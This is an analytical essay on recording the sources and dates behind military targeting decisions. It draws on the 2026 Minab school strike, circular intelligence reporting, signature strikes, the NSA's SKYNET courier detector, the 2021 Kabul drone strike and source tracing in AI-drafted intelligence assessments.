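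The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The school had blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt, and it had been online for years. The rest of the base remained in military use.

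The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence agency, still listed the building as part of the base in 2026. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the region, reportedly used that entry to produce the coordinates without checking it against current imagery. The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If so, the missiles hit where the planners aimed them, and the planners were wrong about what was there.

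US Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to the defense secretary in July that, according to public reporting, an analyst had raised concerns about the building as early as 2019, but officials continued to revalidate it as a target. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times account of a missed note identifying the site as a school. It is unclear whether this note and the analyst's concern are the same. The account also points to flaws in the DIA's target database and a delayed move to its successor.

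The databases also contained warnings about the age of intelligence. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported for CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said commanders did so for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform and repeatedly called for old intelligence to be reverified. The system therefore apparently tracked age, at least roughly. A date field can't protect anyone if commanders can dismiss the warning it triggers. Recording who dismissed the warning, and why,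 is a separate requirement.

Applied to the DIA entry, the four dates look like this:

| Date | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Event: the building's military use | Began at an unknown time and ended between 2013 and 2016 |
| Last observation supporting military use | Not public; presumably before the separation |
| Entry in the database | Not public |
| Last check | Not public; officials reportedly revalidated the target after 2019, on unknown evidence |

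This entry was 10 to 13 years out of date, but a planner could still have cited it with the right agency, the right identifier and a working link. A reviewer could then have retrieved it in minutes and confirmed that the planner had reported it accurately. Even a careful citation won't show that a source is dangerously old unless it includes the date of the underlying observation.

A strike usually depends on several claims of different ages. According to the UN mission, as reported in AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the United States also relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Even if that intelligence was only hours old, it would not have made the claim that the building was military any more current. Each claim therefore needs its own dates, because a single date for the whole target folder would hide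 the age of the oldest claim.

The legal consequences depend partly on who received which warnings. *When Intelligence Fails* argues that commanders are unlikely to bear criminal responsibility under international law unless someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. A general alert that an entry is old is weaker evidence than a note that the building is a school. The UN mission took a harsher view. It found that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, not just negligently. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

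### When an old source is too old

Age alone doesn't make an entry wrong. Most barracks from 2012 are probably still barracks, and rechecking every one would take analysts away from targets that have changed. But small risks add up over a long list. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 listed buildings changes use each year. After ten years without a real check, about 96 of every 1,000 entries would be wrong. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours.

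A sensible rule sets a maximum age for each kind of claim. A report that a commander is inside a building may be useless after a few hours. A description of what the building is for might stay accurate for some months, and a date of birth doesn't expire. Officers can set these limits in peacetime, when they have time to debate them. According to Just Security, US doctrine already requires current target data, and under it targeting officers should not simply accept labels inherited from a database. Just Security also describes outdated intelligence as a known danger, citing the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in which planners reportedly relied on an old map.

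The last human check before a strike also works better with dated images. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes reviewers looking over targets 24 to 48 hours beforehand. If they see something odd, they normally ask for image-comparison software to look for changes. But a reviewer who sees only the latest picture of Minab has little reason to find a wall or an entrance odd. The software should therefore automatically show the newest image next to the one the original description was based on.

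The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also hope for automatic checks against public maps. Such a check might well have flagged the school, which appeared even in Iranian business listings. However, public maps contain mistakes, and an enemy could label an ammunition depot as a kindergarten. A mismatch should make a person look again before approving the strike, but it shouldn't remove the target by itself.

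### What part AI played

The first accounts blamed people. US officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error rather than new technology. They said Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Washington Post (2026) likewise reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photos to build such lists over many years. They said the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed target that analysts would have selected long before.

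Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in much more information than human reviewers can. That may be true of a system set up to search the web and flag contradictions, but not of one that takes the DIA's label as given.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a later account, describes a larger role for AI. It relays a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the internal review. They said Maven included the school, which military records still labeled as an IRGC facility, among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some CENTCOM personnel placed too much confidence in the recommendations. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, a gap Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report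 that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final call, but this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because people may have left the wrong label in the database and Maven may then have turned it into a recommendation. Just Security raises this possibility and warns that software could have made an old error seem reliable. The date adds to this effect, since a recommendation that a program produces in February 2026 looks new even if its only evidence is from before 2016. Any AI output should therefore show the observation date of each source it depends on beside its own date.

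Lawfare argues that the real problem is a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was involved. That seems right about responsibility, but AI's role still matters for deciding what to fix. If Maven drew only on the DIA entry, engineers could change how it handles old entries, but if it had a recent image and still ranked the site highly, they would need to fix something else. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. A thousand targets in a day is one about every 86 seconds. That rate gives some idea of the pressure to accept what the database contained, though it isn't the time anyone had per target, because many people worked in parallel and had prepared much of the list in advance.

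### The investigation as of December 2026

The Pentagon has not published its findings. A US official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. Cohen reports that within a week the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered that stage. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official disagreed, saying that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

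That investigation, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, produced a report in April. CENTCOM has held the report since then and let only a handful of officers see what the interviews revealed. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That is plausible for an entry this old, and it also shows how poor dating forces investigators to reconstruct a history that the database could have kept.

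Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for the report. Kaine asked for answers by August 14, including why the analyst's concerns went unheeded. Representative Jason Crow asked for a publication date by October 26. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the November 3 midterm elections. By early December there was still no public sign of the findings. Most of what is known about the database entry, the warnings and Maven therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have an interest in blaming another office or the software.

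President Trump said in July that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated. Such accusations are likely to become more common, and the best answer is an original file with a known origin and a hash from the day someone first stored it.

### The death toll, traced to its sources

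The published death tolls differ, and tracing them is a useful exercise. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives a breakdown from Minab's prosecutor: 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. These add up to 155, but the prosecutor's total is 156. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites Iran's ambassador to the United Nations for a toll of at least 175.

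| Death toll | Origin of the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 156, including 120 schoolchildren | Minab's prosecutor | Shalev |
| 157, including 123 children | UN fact-finding mission | EconoTimes, Shalev |
| At least 165 | Not stated | Just Security |
| 168, most of them children | Iranian state media | Associated Press |
| 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all | Iranian state media | Cohen |
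| At least 168 | Information received by the UN, origin not stated | EconoTimes |
| At least 175 | Iran's ambassador to the UN | Newswav |

The UN mission's count is not final, but it is probably the best available because the mission is independent of both governments and had months to investigate.

The number 168 appears three times, but two of the figures come from Iranian state media and the UN's may too, so the repetition doesn't show that three parties counted the dead. In one state-media version 168 is the total, and in the other it is the number of children. Perhaps state media published different figures at different times, or somebody misread the total while copying it. Only the original broadcasts or articles could settle this.

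Attribution can also change as a figure is repeated. AsiaOne cites Iranian officials for a toll of more than 150, including around 120 schoolchildren. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) gives almost the same numbers as part of the UN mission's findings. A hurried reader could take these for two separate confirmations.

### Circular reporting

Intelligence analysts call this problem *circular reporting*. Several reports seem to confirm one another but all come from one source. For example, an informant tells one agency that a man has joined an armed group. The agency shares the report with a second agency, which summarizes it for a third. An analyst who searches for the man's name then finds three differently worded reports from three agencies. In the worst case, the first agency reads the third agency's report and treats it as confirmation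 of its own.

The effect on a judgment can be large, and a short calculation shows how large. Suppose that, before any report arrives, there is a 5 percent chance that the man belongs to the group. Suppose also that such a report is five times as likely to appear if he is a member as if he isn't. Statisticians call this figure the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it's false:

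odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 5 percent means odds of 5 to 95, or 1/19. If the three reports are independent, each multiplies the odds by 5:

1/19 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/19, which is a probability of 125/144, or about 87 percent

If two of them merely copy the first, only the first counts:

1/19 × 5 = 5/19, which is a probability of 5/24, or about 21 percent

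Suppose 40,000 men are in the same position, of whom 2,000 are members and 38,000 are not, and an informant reports half of the members and a tenth of the non-members. Requiring one report leaves 1,000 members and 3,800 non-members, so about 21 percent of those reported are members. Requiring reports from three independent informants leaves 250 members and 38 non-members, which raises the share to about 87 percent. Requiring two copies of the first report removes nobody, because the copies exist for all 4,800 men.

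Two reports are independent only if, once we know whether the man is a member, learning that one report exists does not make the other more or less likely. Reports can be dependent even if nobody copied anything, for example when two analysts separately misread the same blurred photograph. Repeated checks can be dependent too. If the officials who revalidated the Minab target looked only at the existing entry, each revalidation had a likelihood ratio of 1 and added no evidence.

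The opposite mistake is also serious. An analyst who treats three independent reports as copies of one will put the chance at 21 percent instead of 87, and may leave a dangerous man off the list. Comparing the wording won't reliably prevent either error, because copyists paraphrase and independent witnesses sometimes use the same phrase. The analyst has to trace each report back and count the distinct origins. If one trail ends in "origin unknown", the analyst should calculate the chance twice, counting that report first as a copy and then as independent, and report the range. With two origins known to be separate and a third report of unknown origin, the range is about 57 to 87 percent.

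Language models make it more common to mistake one report for several sources, because an agency can now produce many summaries of a report at almost no cost. A later search may return several of these summaries, and a model that writes from them may describe the report's claim as confirmed by multiple sources. If each summary's entry links to the document it summarizes, software can group the summaries by original report before passing them to the model.

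Secrecy is the main obstacle to all this. An agency may refuse to identify its informant even to close partners, often for good reason. It could instead give each informant a random code and attach it to every report derived from their information. Analysts elsewhere could then see that two reports share an origin without learning who it is. But a hostile reader who collected enough reports with the same code might identify the informant from what that person knew. For the most sensitive informants, the agency could keep the codes secret and, when asked about two reports, say only whether they share an origin.

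## Recording judgments based on patterns of behavior

A reviewer can check a claim that a man crossed a border against the border-crossing record. Some judgments have no such source. For example, an analyst may conclude that a man carries messages for al-Qaeda because his phone moves between certain towns on certain days and is often off, but there is no document identifying him as a courier. The phone records may all be accurate, correctly dated and easy to retrieve, and the analyst may still be wrong, because a truck driver's phone could show the same pattern.

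When a judgment based on behavior is wrong though the data are accurate, the error lies in the step from the data to the conclusion, so the decision record has to preserve that step too. The step includes choosing which behaviors count as suspicious and how closely a person must match them, and ideally estimating how many innocent people would also match. An analyst watching drone video may do all of this mentally, while a trained model does much of it with numbers set during training rather than by a person. Unless someone records this step, a reviewer will find only the raw data and the conclusion.

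### Signature strikes

A *signature strike* is an attack on unidentified people because their behavior matches a pattern. US drone strikes began in Yemen in November 2002 and in Pakistan in June 2004. *Dirty dancing* (Gregory, 2016) describes how the targets in Pakistan changed from al-Qaeda's leaders to Taliban foot soldiers, and then to unknown people with a suspicious "pattern of life". According to Common Dreams (2013), the first public reference to a signature strike appears to date from February 2008, when the New York Times reported that the United States and Pakistan had agreed to relax the need to confirm a target's identity.

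ProPublica collected some officials' definitions of the signature, which differ widely. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, defined it as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, described armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border, or taking part in a training exercise. Munter's definition would cover a large share of the men in any village, while Blair's is much narrower but could still include armed guards on their way to work.

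The government defended the intelligence as thorough. Officials told reporters that it drew on days of drone surveillance as well as other sources, and that people who seemed junior could still be key to an organization. One said in 2010 that the CIA made sure that the targets' actions over time had "made it obvious that they are a threat". There is also a legal argument that a soldier in a war may attack an enemy fighter without knowing his name, and nobody would expect him to know it on a conventional battlefield.

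That argument works only if the behavior shows that someone is a fighter. Reprieve, a human rights group, cites CIA documents leaked to the news service McClatchy, which reported that drone operators "weren't always certain who they were killing". This could mean that operators didn't know people's names, which the government openly accepted, or that they didn't know whether the people were militants, which would be far more serious. A record of the pattern and the observations for each strike would let an investigator tell which it was.

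### The limits on such strikes, then and now

In May 2013 President Obama approved rules for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. The main conditions, quoted by Utah Public Radio (2016), were "near certainty" that the target, either a known high-value terrorist or someone else who could lawfully be attacked, was present and "near certainty" that the strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The 2013 White House guidance has a separate section on approving force against targets other than identified high-value terrorists, so it did not end strikes on unidentified people. Reprieve cites 2015 media reports that Obama had secretly let signature strikes continue in Pakistan, and probably in Yemen.

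PBS reported that a White House spokesman said the 2013 standards gave civilians more protection than was required. But The Intercept (2016) objected that the document gives no new insight into what kind of intelligence a decision to kill requires. The objection matters more for record-keeping, because "near certainty" describes how sure an official feels, and a reviewer can't test that without knowing what produced it.

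The Biden administration's rules were stricter about identity. Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* (October 2022), the president approved targets by name. A strike on anyone else needed a "variance", which the president could grant case by case or in advance as part of a countrywide plan. Agencies had to send a preliminary report within 48 hours of an operation and a formal one within seven days. These reports were supposed to assess how many people the operation had killed and who they were.

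President Trump rescinded that memorandum on January 30, 2025, and reinstated the rules from his first term, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). Those rules, the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), keep the near-certainty standard for noncombatants but do not require proposals to distinguish identified high-value terrorists from other targets. The public version appears to redact how certain an agency must be that the intended target is present.

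A proposal under the 2017 rules must include supporting intelligence for the target "or set of targets". Agencies report within 14 days of the end of an operation or campaign, or when it comes up for renewal. Since a campaign can last for months, agencies may report a strike late and together with many others. The ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill* criticizes the rules for allowing force against a broad range of unspecified groups. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that further widened the range of people commanders can target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*.

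Strikes on boats raise the same question of identity. Since September 2025, US forces have attacked vessels in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that they link to drug trafficking groups. The campaign was still under way on November 30, 2026, when a strike killed six people, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026). The Pentagon's latest report on civilian casualties lists no civilians among the dead. Government officials interviewed for *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) called the report "sickening" and a "joke." It is unclear whether the military knew the crews' names or what evidence it kept about them. Outsiders cannot check the count of zero civilians without knowing why the military classed each person on board as a non-civilian.

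### How SKYNET looked for couriers

The most detailed public example of a pattern learned by a machine is SKYNET, a program run by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. Former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked two sets of slides about it, and The Intercept published them in 2015. The more technical set, the NSA's *SKYNET* presentation on courier detection, begins with a few phones that the agency had linked to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The agency wanted to find other phones that "behave similarly".

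The program used metadata, such as when and where a phone connects to the network, but not what anyone says. It scanned about 55 million *selectors* (identifiers such as phone and SIM card numbers) that had appeared in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. Later accounts often report this as 55 million people, but one person may have several numbers.

The NSA's other *SKYNET* slides list some of the behaviors it looked for:

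- repeated visits to places of interest
- travel on particular days of the week
- similar travel patterns or contacts to those of other phones
- little use, with incoming calls only
- frequent changes of SIM card or handset
- frequent switching off

Gorilla Radio's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), a repost of an Ars Technica article, reports more than 80 such properties. Many have ordinary explanations. For example, people switch phones off to save the battery and change SIM cards to get cheaper calls.

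To test the method, the NSA took seven known courier phones and set one aside. It trained a detector on the other six and on 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani selectors that it assumed belonged to non-targets. It then checked how highly the detector scored the phone it had set aside, and repeated the process with each of the other six phones set aside in turn.

The simplest detector measured how closely a phone's behavior matched the average for the known couriers. A better one used a *random forest*, a method that builds many small decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their results. The agency later added training examples by collecting phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" and keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns. The last column below applies each error rate to all 55 million selectors.

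| Detector | Wrongly flagged when it finds half of the couriers | Implied false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average courier | 20% or 43%, depending on the behaviors used | 11 or 24 million |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 4,400 |

### How to read SKYNET's error rates

The error rate of 0.008 percent in the slides is uncertain because it represents only eight false alarms among 100,000 test selectors. Chance alone could have made that number several higher or lower, so the implied total of false alarms could be anywhere from roughly 1,900 to 8,700. It is also unclear from the slides whether the agency tested the detector on the same random selectors it used for training. If it did, the true error rate would probably be higher.

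Seven couriers are too few to show how many others the detector would miss. With the cutoff at the middle of the seven scores, the detector might find anywhere from about 18 to 82 percent of all couriers, assuming the seven were a random sample. They probably weren't, because they were the ones the agency had already found. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports the same basic objection from Ars Technica, that there were not enough known terrorists to learn from.

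The result also depended on whom the NSA compared the couriers with. In early experiments, the simplest detector had an *equal error rate* of 10 to 20 percent, meaning the error rate when misses and false alarms are equally common. It did much worse when the comparison group was limited to phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan. An error rate measured on one population can therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same model.

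The agency had some evidence in its favor. It ranked all 55 million selectors and looked at the top 100. Six were already "tasked", meaning that the NSA was collecting on them, while a random 100 would contain about 0.13 on average. So the ranking picked out phones that interested analysts. But analysts can task an innocent person's phone, and the slides don't establish what the other 94 were. The test may also be partly circular, since the reports that supplied the extra training examples could also have led analysts to task some of those phones.

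The larger dispute concerns what happened to the people behind the matches. Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarizes the Ars Technica critique, which draws on the data scientist Patrick Ball. It also quotes a former director of both the CIA and the NSA, who said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". His remark shows that metadata contributed to strikes, but not that a SKYNET score did. The courier slides describe a search for phones, label the findings preliminary, and don't mention strikes. The headline's "thousands" would require a link from score to strike that nobody has documented publicly.

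One publicly known match is Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. According to a catalog entry for the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) slides, they label him a member of a terrorist group because of his travel to Peshawar and Lahore. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports that Zaidan has "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda. A journalist who covers militants has to travel to meet them and keep in touch with people who know them, so his phone activity could easily resemble a courier's. Even if the program measured his movements accurately, a reviewer would need to know whether anyone had considered his job as an explanation.

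### Why most matches can be wrong

When targets are rare, even a very good detector can flag more non-targets than targets. Suppose a population of 50 million includes 2,000 targets. A detector that finds half of the targets and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of everyone else would flag 1,000 targets and about 5,000 other people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True targets | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
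| Everyone else | about 5,000 | about 49,993,000 | 49,998,000 |

Only about 1,000 of the 6,000 people flagged are true targets, or one in six. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before the match, the odds that a given person is a target are about 1 to 25,000. A match is 5,000 times as likely for a target as for anyone else (50 percent divided by 0.01 percent), so the odds afterward are:

1/25,000 × 5,000 = 1/5, which is a probability of 1/6

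The detector's overall accuracy hides this. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the detector classifies 99.988 percent of the 50 million people correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would classify 99.996 percent of them correctly.

The share of correct matches also depends heavily on the number of targets, which analysts usually know least about. With 200 targets among the 50 million, the same detector would produce 100 true matches and 5,000 false ones, so about 2 percent of matches would be correct. With 20,000 targets, about 67 percent would be. For half of the matches from SKYNET's best detector to be correct at the tested cutoff, about 8,800 of the 55 million selectors would have to belong to couriers. The slides don't include an estimate of the real number.

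Whether one in six is good enough depends on how the agency uses the list. For finding people to investigate, it is a huge improvement on one in 25,000, although about 5,000 innocent people would come under closer surveillance. Using the same list to choose people to strike would be indefensible. The record should therefore state what the agency intended the score for, so that a reviewer can tell if a list of leads was later used as a list of targets.

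As with circular reports, further checks raise the odds only if they add new evidence. Rereading the travel records that produced a match adds no new evidence, but searching the man's house could add some.

### The Kabul strike of August 29, 2021

People make the same kinds of mistakes without a model. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, a US drone strike on a white Toyota Corolla driven by Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military called the attack self-defense, not a signature strike, but nothing in the official accounts suggests that it knew who Ahmadi was. The military picked out his car by its movements and what people did around it. The 2017 rules don't apply to unit self-defense, so their reporting duties would not cover a similar strike today.

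Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. According to the briefing transcript from U.S. Central Command (2021), more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats arrived in the 36 hours before the strike, and some of them conflicted. One recurring detail was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. As many as six drones watched a compound that the military linked to the group. A white Corolla arrived there at 8:52 a.m.

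| Time | Observation | Interpretation that day | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | Two men stop at the compound and receive a bag | Contact with ISIS-K; the airport bomber had used a computer bag | Car and driver posed no threat |
| 9:35 a.m. | The car reaches a second compound | Another stop on a suspicious route | The site included an aid group's office |
| 11:19 a.m. | Men unload bags and jugs there | Seemed to fit a new report that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies | Car and driver posed no threat |
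| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | Men load items into the trunk | Explosives | Water, according to press investigations |
| 4:51 p.m. | A man approaches the parked car | A co-conspirator | Unlikely to have had ties to ISIS-K |
| 4:53 p.m. | The missile hits and a large fireball follows | Explosives in the car | Most likely gas from a propane tank |

The press investigations by The New York Times and The Washington Post appear in Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021). The detail about the computer bag comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*.

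Eight hours of watching added very little evidence. Aid workers often load containers into cars, so the likelihood ratio for that observation is close to 1, and a dozen such observations would hardly change the odds. But the team seems to have treated each one as support for the last. General Frank McKenzie, who then led CENTCOM, said the team had cross-checked what it saw against all the available intelligence. It had, but the same intelligence had made ordinary errands look suspicious.

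#### What the team missed

The team reported two adult men at the scene, one inside the car and one outside. After reports of civilian casualties, the team reviewed the footage and found a few partly hidden figures moving in the compound. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found that the video showed a child there two minutes before launch. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports his remark that nobody noticed the child in real time. The support teams operating the drones could add context only through a secure chat.

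The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* describes 66 partly redacted pages of CENTCOM's first investigation. One witness learned of possible civilian casualties about 20 minutes after the strike, and within three hours analysts believed that three children had died. Three days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still called it "righteous". McKenzie acknowledged the mistake on September 17.

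#### What the inspector general concluded

Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. His report is classified, but the Department of Defense's public summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), gives the main conclusions. ("CIVCAS" means civilian casualties.) Said found no violation of the law of war. He blamed "execution errors" combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he describes an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

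Said and McKenzie seem to disagree about where the original error occurred. McKenzie maintained that the compound was an ISIS-K site, since rockets were fired from there the next day, and that the intelligence was wrong about the car. Said thought the intelligence was probably correct and that the error was in connecting it to "that house and that car". They may both be partly right. A record with separate entries for "ISIS-K uses this house" and "this is the car in the reports", each with its own sources, would make their disagreement much easier to resolve.

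Critics disputed the legal finding. Human Rights Watch (2021) saw compelling evidence that the team had failed in its duty to take all feasible steps to verify the target. The Pentagon answered that the people involved had little time and saw less than investigators could see later. McKenzie said that "this was not a rushed strike", but also that there had been no time to study the target's pattern of life. Both statements could be true, because the team had hours to watch one car but not the days it would need to learn its driver's normal routine.

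The Intercept (2021) wrote that the case suggested the evidence behind deadly strikes is often "razor thin". Said warned against drawing conclusions about other strikes from such an unusual one. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* finds it hard not to doubt the program's basic methods. One strike can't show how often such errors happen. But journalists discovered this error in a capital city with many witnesses, and similar errors in remote places would be much harder to discover.

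Outsiders have little more information. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) is classified too. In a broader evaluation of CENTCOM's strikes, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2021) found that the command had followed targeting doctrine but could improve its documentation of civilian casualties.

### What to store

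For any judgment based on a pattern, the decision record needs these fields in addition to the identifiers and dates of each source:

| Field | Minimum content |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | The video, images or phone records that the team or system had, including parts that nobody viewed |
| Pattern definition | The behaviors that count, in writing, with the version, the date and the person who approved it |
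| Training data | The examples that the model learned from, who labeled them and on what evidence, and which labels were only assumed |
| Model version | The exact model, or a hash of its file |
| Score and threshold | The person's score, the cutoff that day, who set it, why, and how many people scored above it |
| Error rates | False alarms and misses, the population and date of the test, the counts behind each rate, and the estimated number of true targets |
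| Innocent explanations | Each one considered, how well it fits the observations, and why the team rejected it |
| Contrary observations | Anything that fits the pattern poorly, with its time and who noticed it |

A purely human judgment, like the one in Kabul, has no model version or score, but the other fields still apply, as far as anyone can fill them in. A team that doesn't know the error rate of its own judgments should write "unknown".

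Raw data is the hardest field to justify keeping, because it includes information about innocent people. To preserve everything SKYNET used, the NSA would have to hold records of the movements of 55 million phones for as long as anyone might want to review a decision. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full data for everyone the system flagged and for a random sample of those it didn't, and delete the rest on schedule. The sample would let a reviewer see what ordinary behavior looked like at the time. For a strike, the agency should keep all the video, since nobody can know in advance which parts a reviewer will need.

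The threshold should have its own entry because a small change in it can add thousands of names even if the model and the evidence stay the same. The same issue arises with Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored people in Gaza for suspected militant ties.

To measure error rates, an agency can check a random sample of matches using evidence the model didn't have. If 17 of 100 sampled matches prove correct, the true share is probably between 10 and 26 percent. Many cases will stay unresolved. If 12 of the 100 are correct, 58 are wrong and 30 can't be settled, the agency should report that 12 to 42 percent of the sample were correct. Dropping the unresolved cases would give 17 percent, a more precise figure than the evidence supports.

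An analyst under pressure may type "none plausible" in the field for innocent explanations every time, without thinking. It would help if someone who did not propose the target wrote an innocent explanation before the team saw the next observation. In Kabul, that person might have asked at 9:35 what the second compound was. Said's public recommendations include procedures to reduce confirmation bias, and this could be one such procedure.

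Contrary observations often come from people outside the group making the decision, such as the drone support teams in Kabul. The system should automatically copy their chat messages into the decision record, with timestamps, even if nobody replied.

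## Linking each statement in an AI-written assessment to its source

Suppose an analyst gives a language model 300 documents about a man and asks it to draft a nomination. Within a minute, the model produces a page of fluent text with numbered citations. The draft can mislead even if the agency has identified, dated and stored every document properly, because nothing guarantees that each cited passage supports the sentence that cites it.

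US intelligence agencies appear to have no settled method for checking that statements in an AI-written assessment trace back to their sources. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of an Air Force wing asks how to verify that model-written summaries meet the ICD 203 standards, including traceability to underlying sources. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), a research note in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Debora Pfaff argues that current policy and tradecraft don't establish how to validate a judgment that came from a machine. She recommends marking which parts of a product AI contributed, which would show reviewers which sentences to check first but wouldn't identify their sources.

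### Where a source can get lost

Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and then writes from them, has six steps, and the system can lose a source or attach it to the wrong statement at any of them.

The software first splits each document into passages, often about 100 words long. This can separate a fact from the information a reader needs to interpret it. For example, the subject's name may appear once in a report, followed by three pages of "he", or a warning that the informant has lied before may appear only at the top. Each passage should therefore include its page number and the document's identifier, dates and any reliability warning.

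Next, the software builds an index. A word index lists the passages that contain each word. An *embedding* index stores each passage as a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Both kinds can miss scanned pages that the software couldn't read, and both can go out of date, so that the model receives the old text of a report the agency has since corrected. A word index may treat two spellings of an Arabic name as unrelated, while an embedding index may barely distinguish two men with similar names.

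The search then converts the analyst's question into the same form and retrieves the closest passages. With embeddings, the usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows **a** and **b**:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

A value near 1 means that two texts are about similar things, but one may not support the other. For example, "He joined the group" and "He refused to join the group" can get a high score.

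Many relevant sources are lost during the search. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) describes a small research agent whose search found only 43.2 percent of the papers it should have cited, although the collection contained all of them. The agent cited 91 to 93 percent of the relevant papers the search found, or about 40 percent of the total (0.432 × 0.92 ≈ 0.40). A better writing model could have added almost none of the other citations, because the search had missed nearly all of those papers.

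A ranking program usually reorders the results and passes only the top few to the model. Five summaries of one report can fill those places and push out the only independent account, which is another reason to group summaries by original report.

The model then writes its text from the passages. It may merge facts about two men, drop a "possibly" or add something it learned in training. It then attaches a marker to each sentence, and software turns the marker into a full reference. A marker can easily point to the passage next to the correct one.

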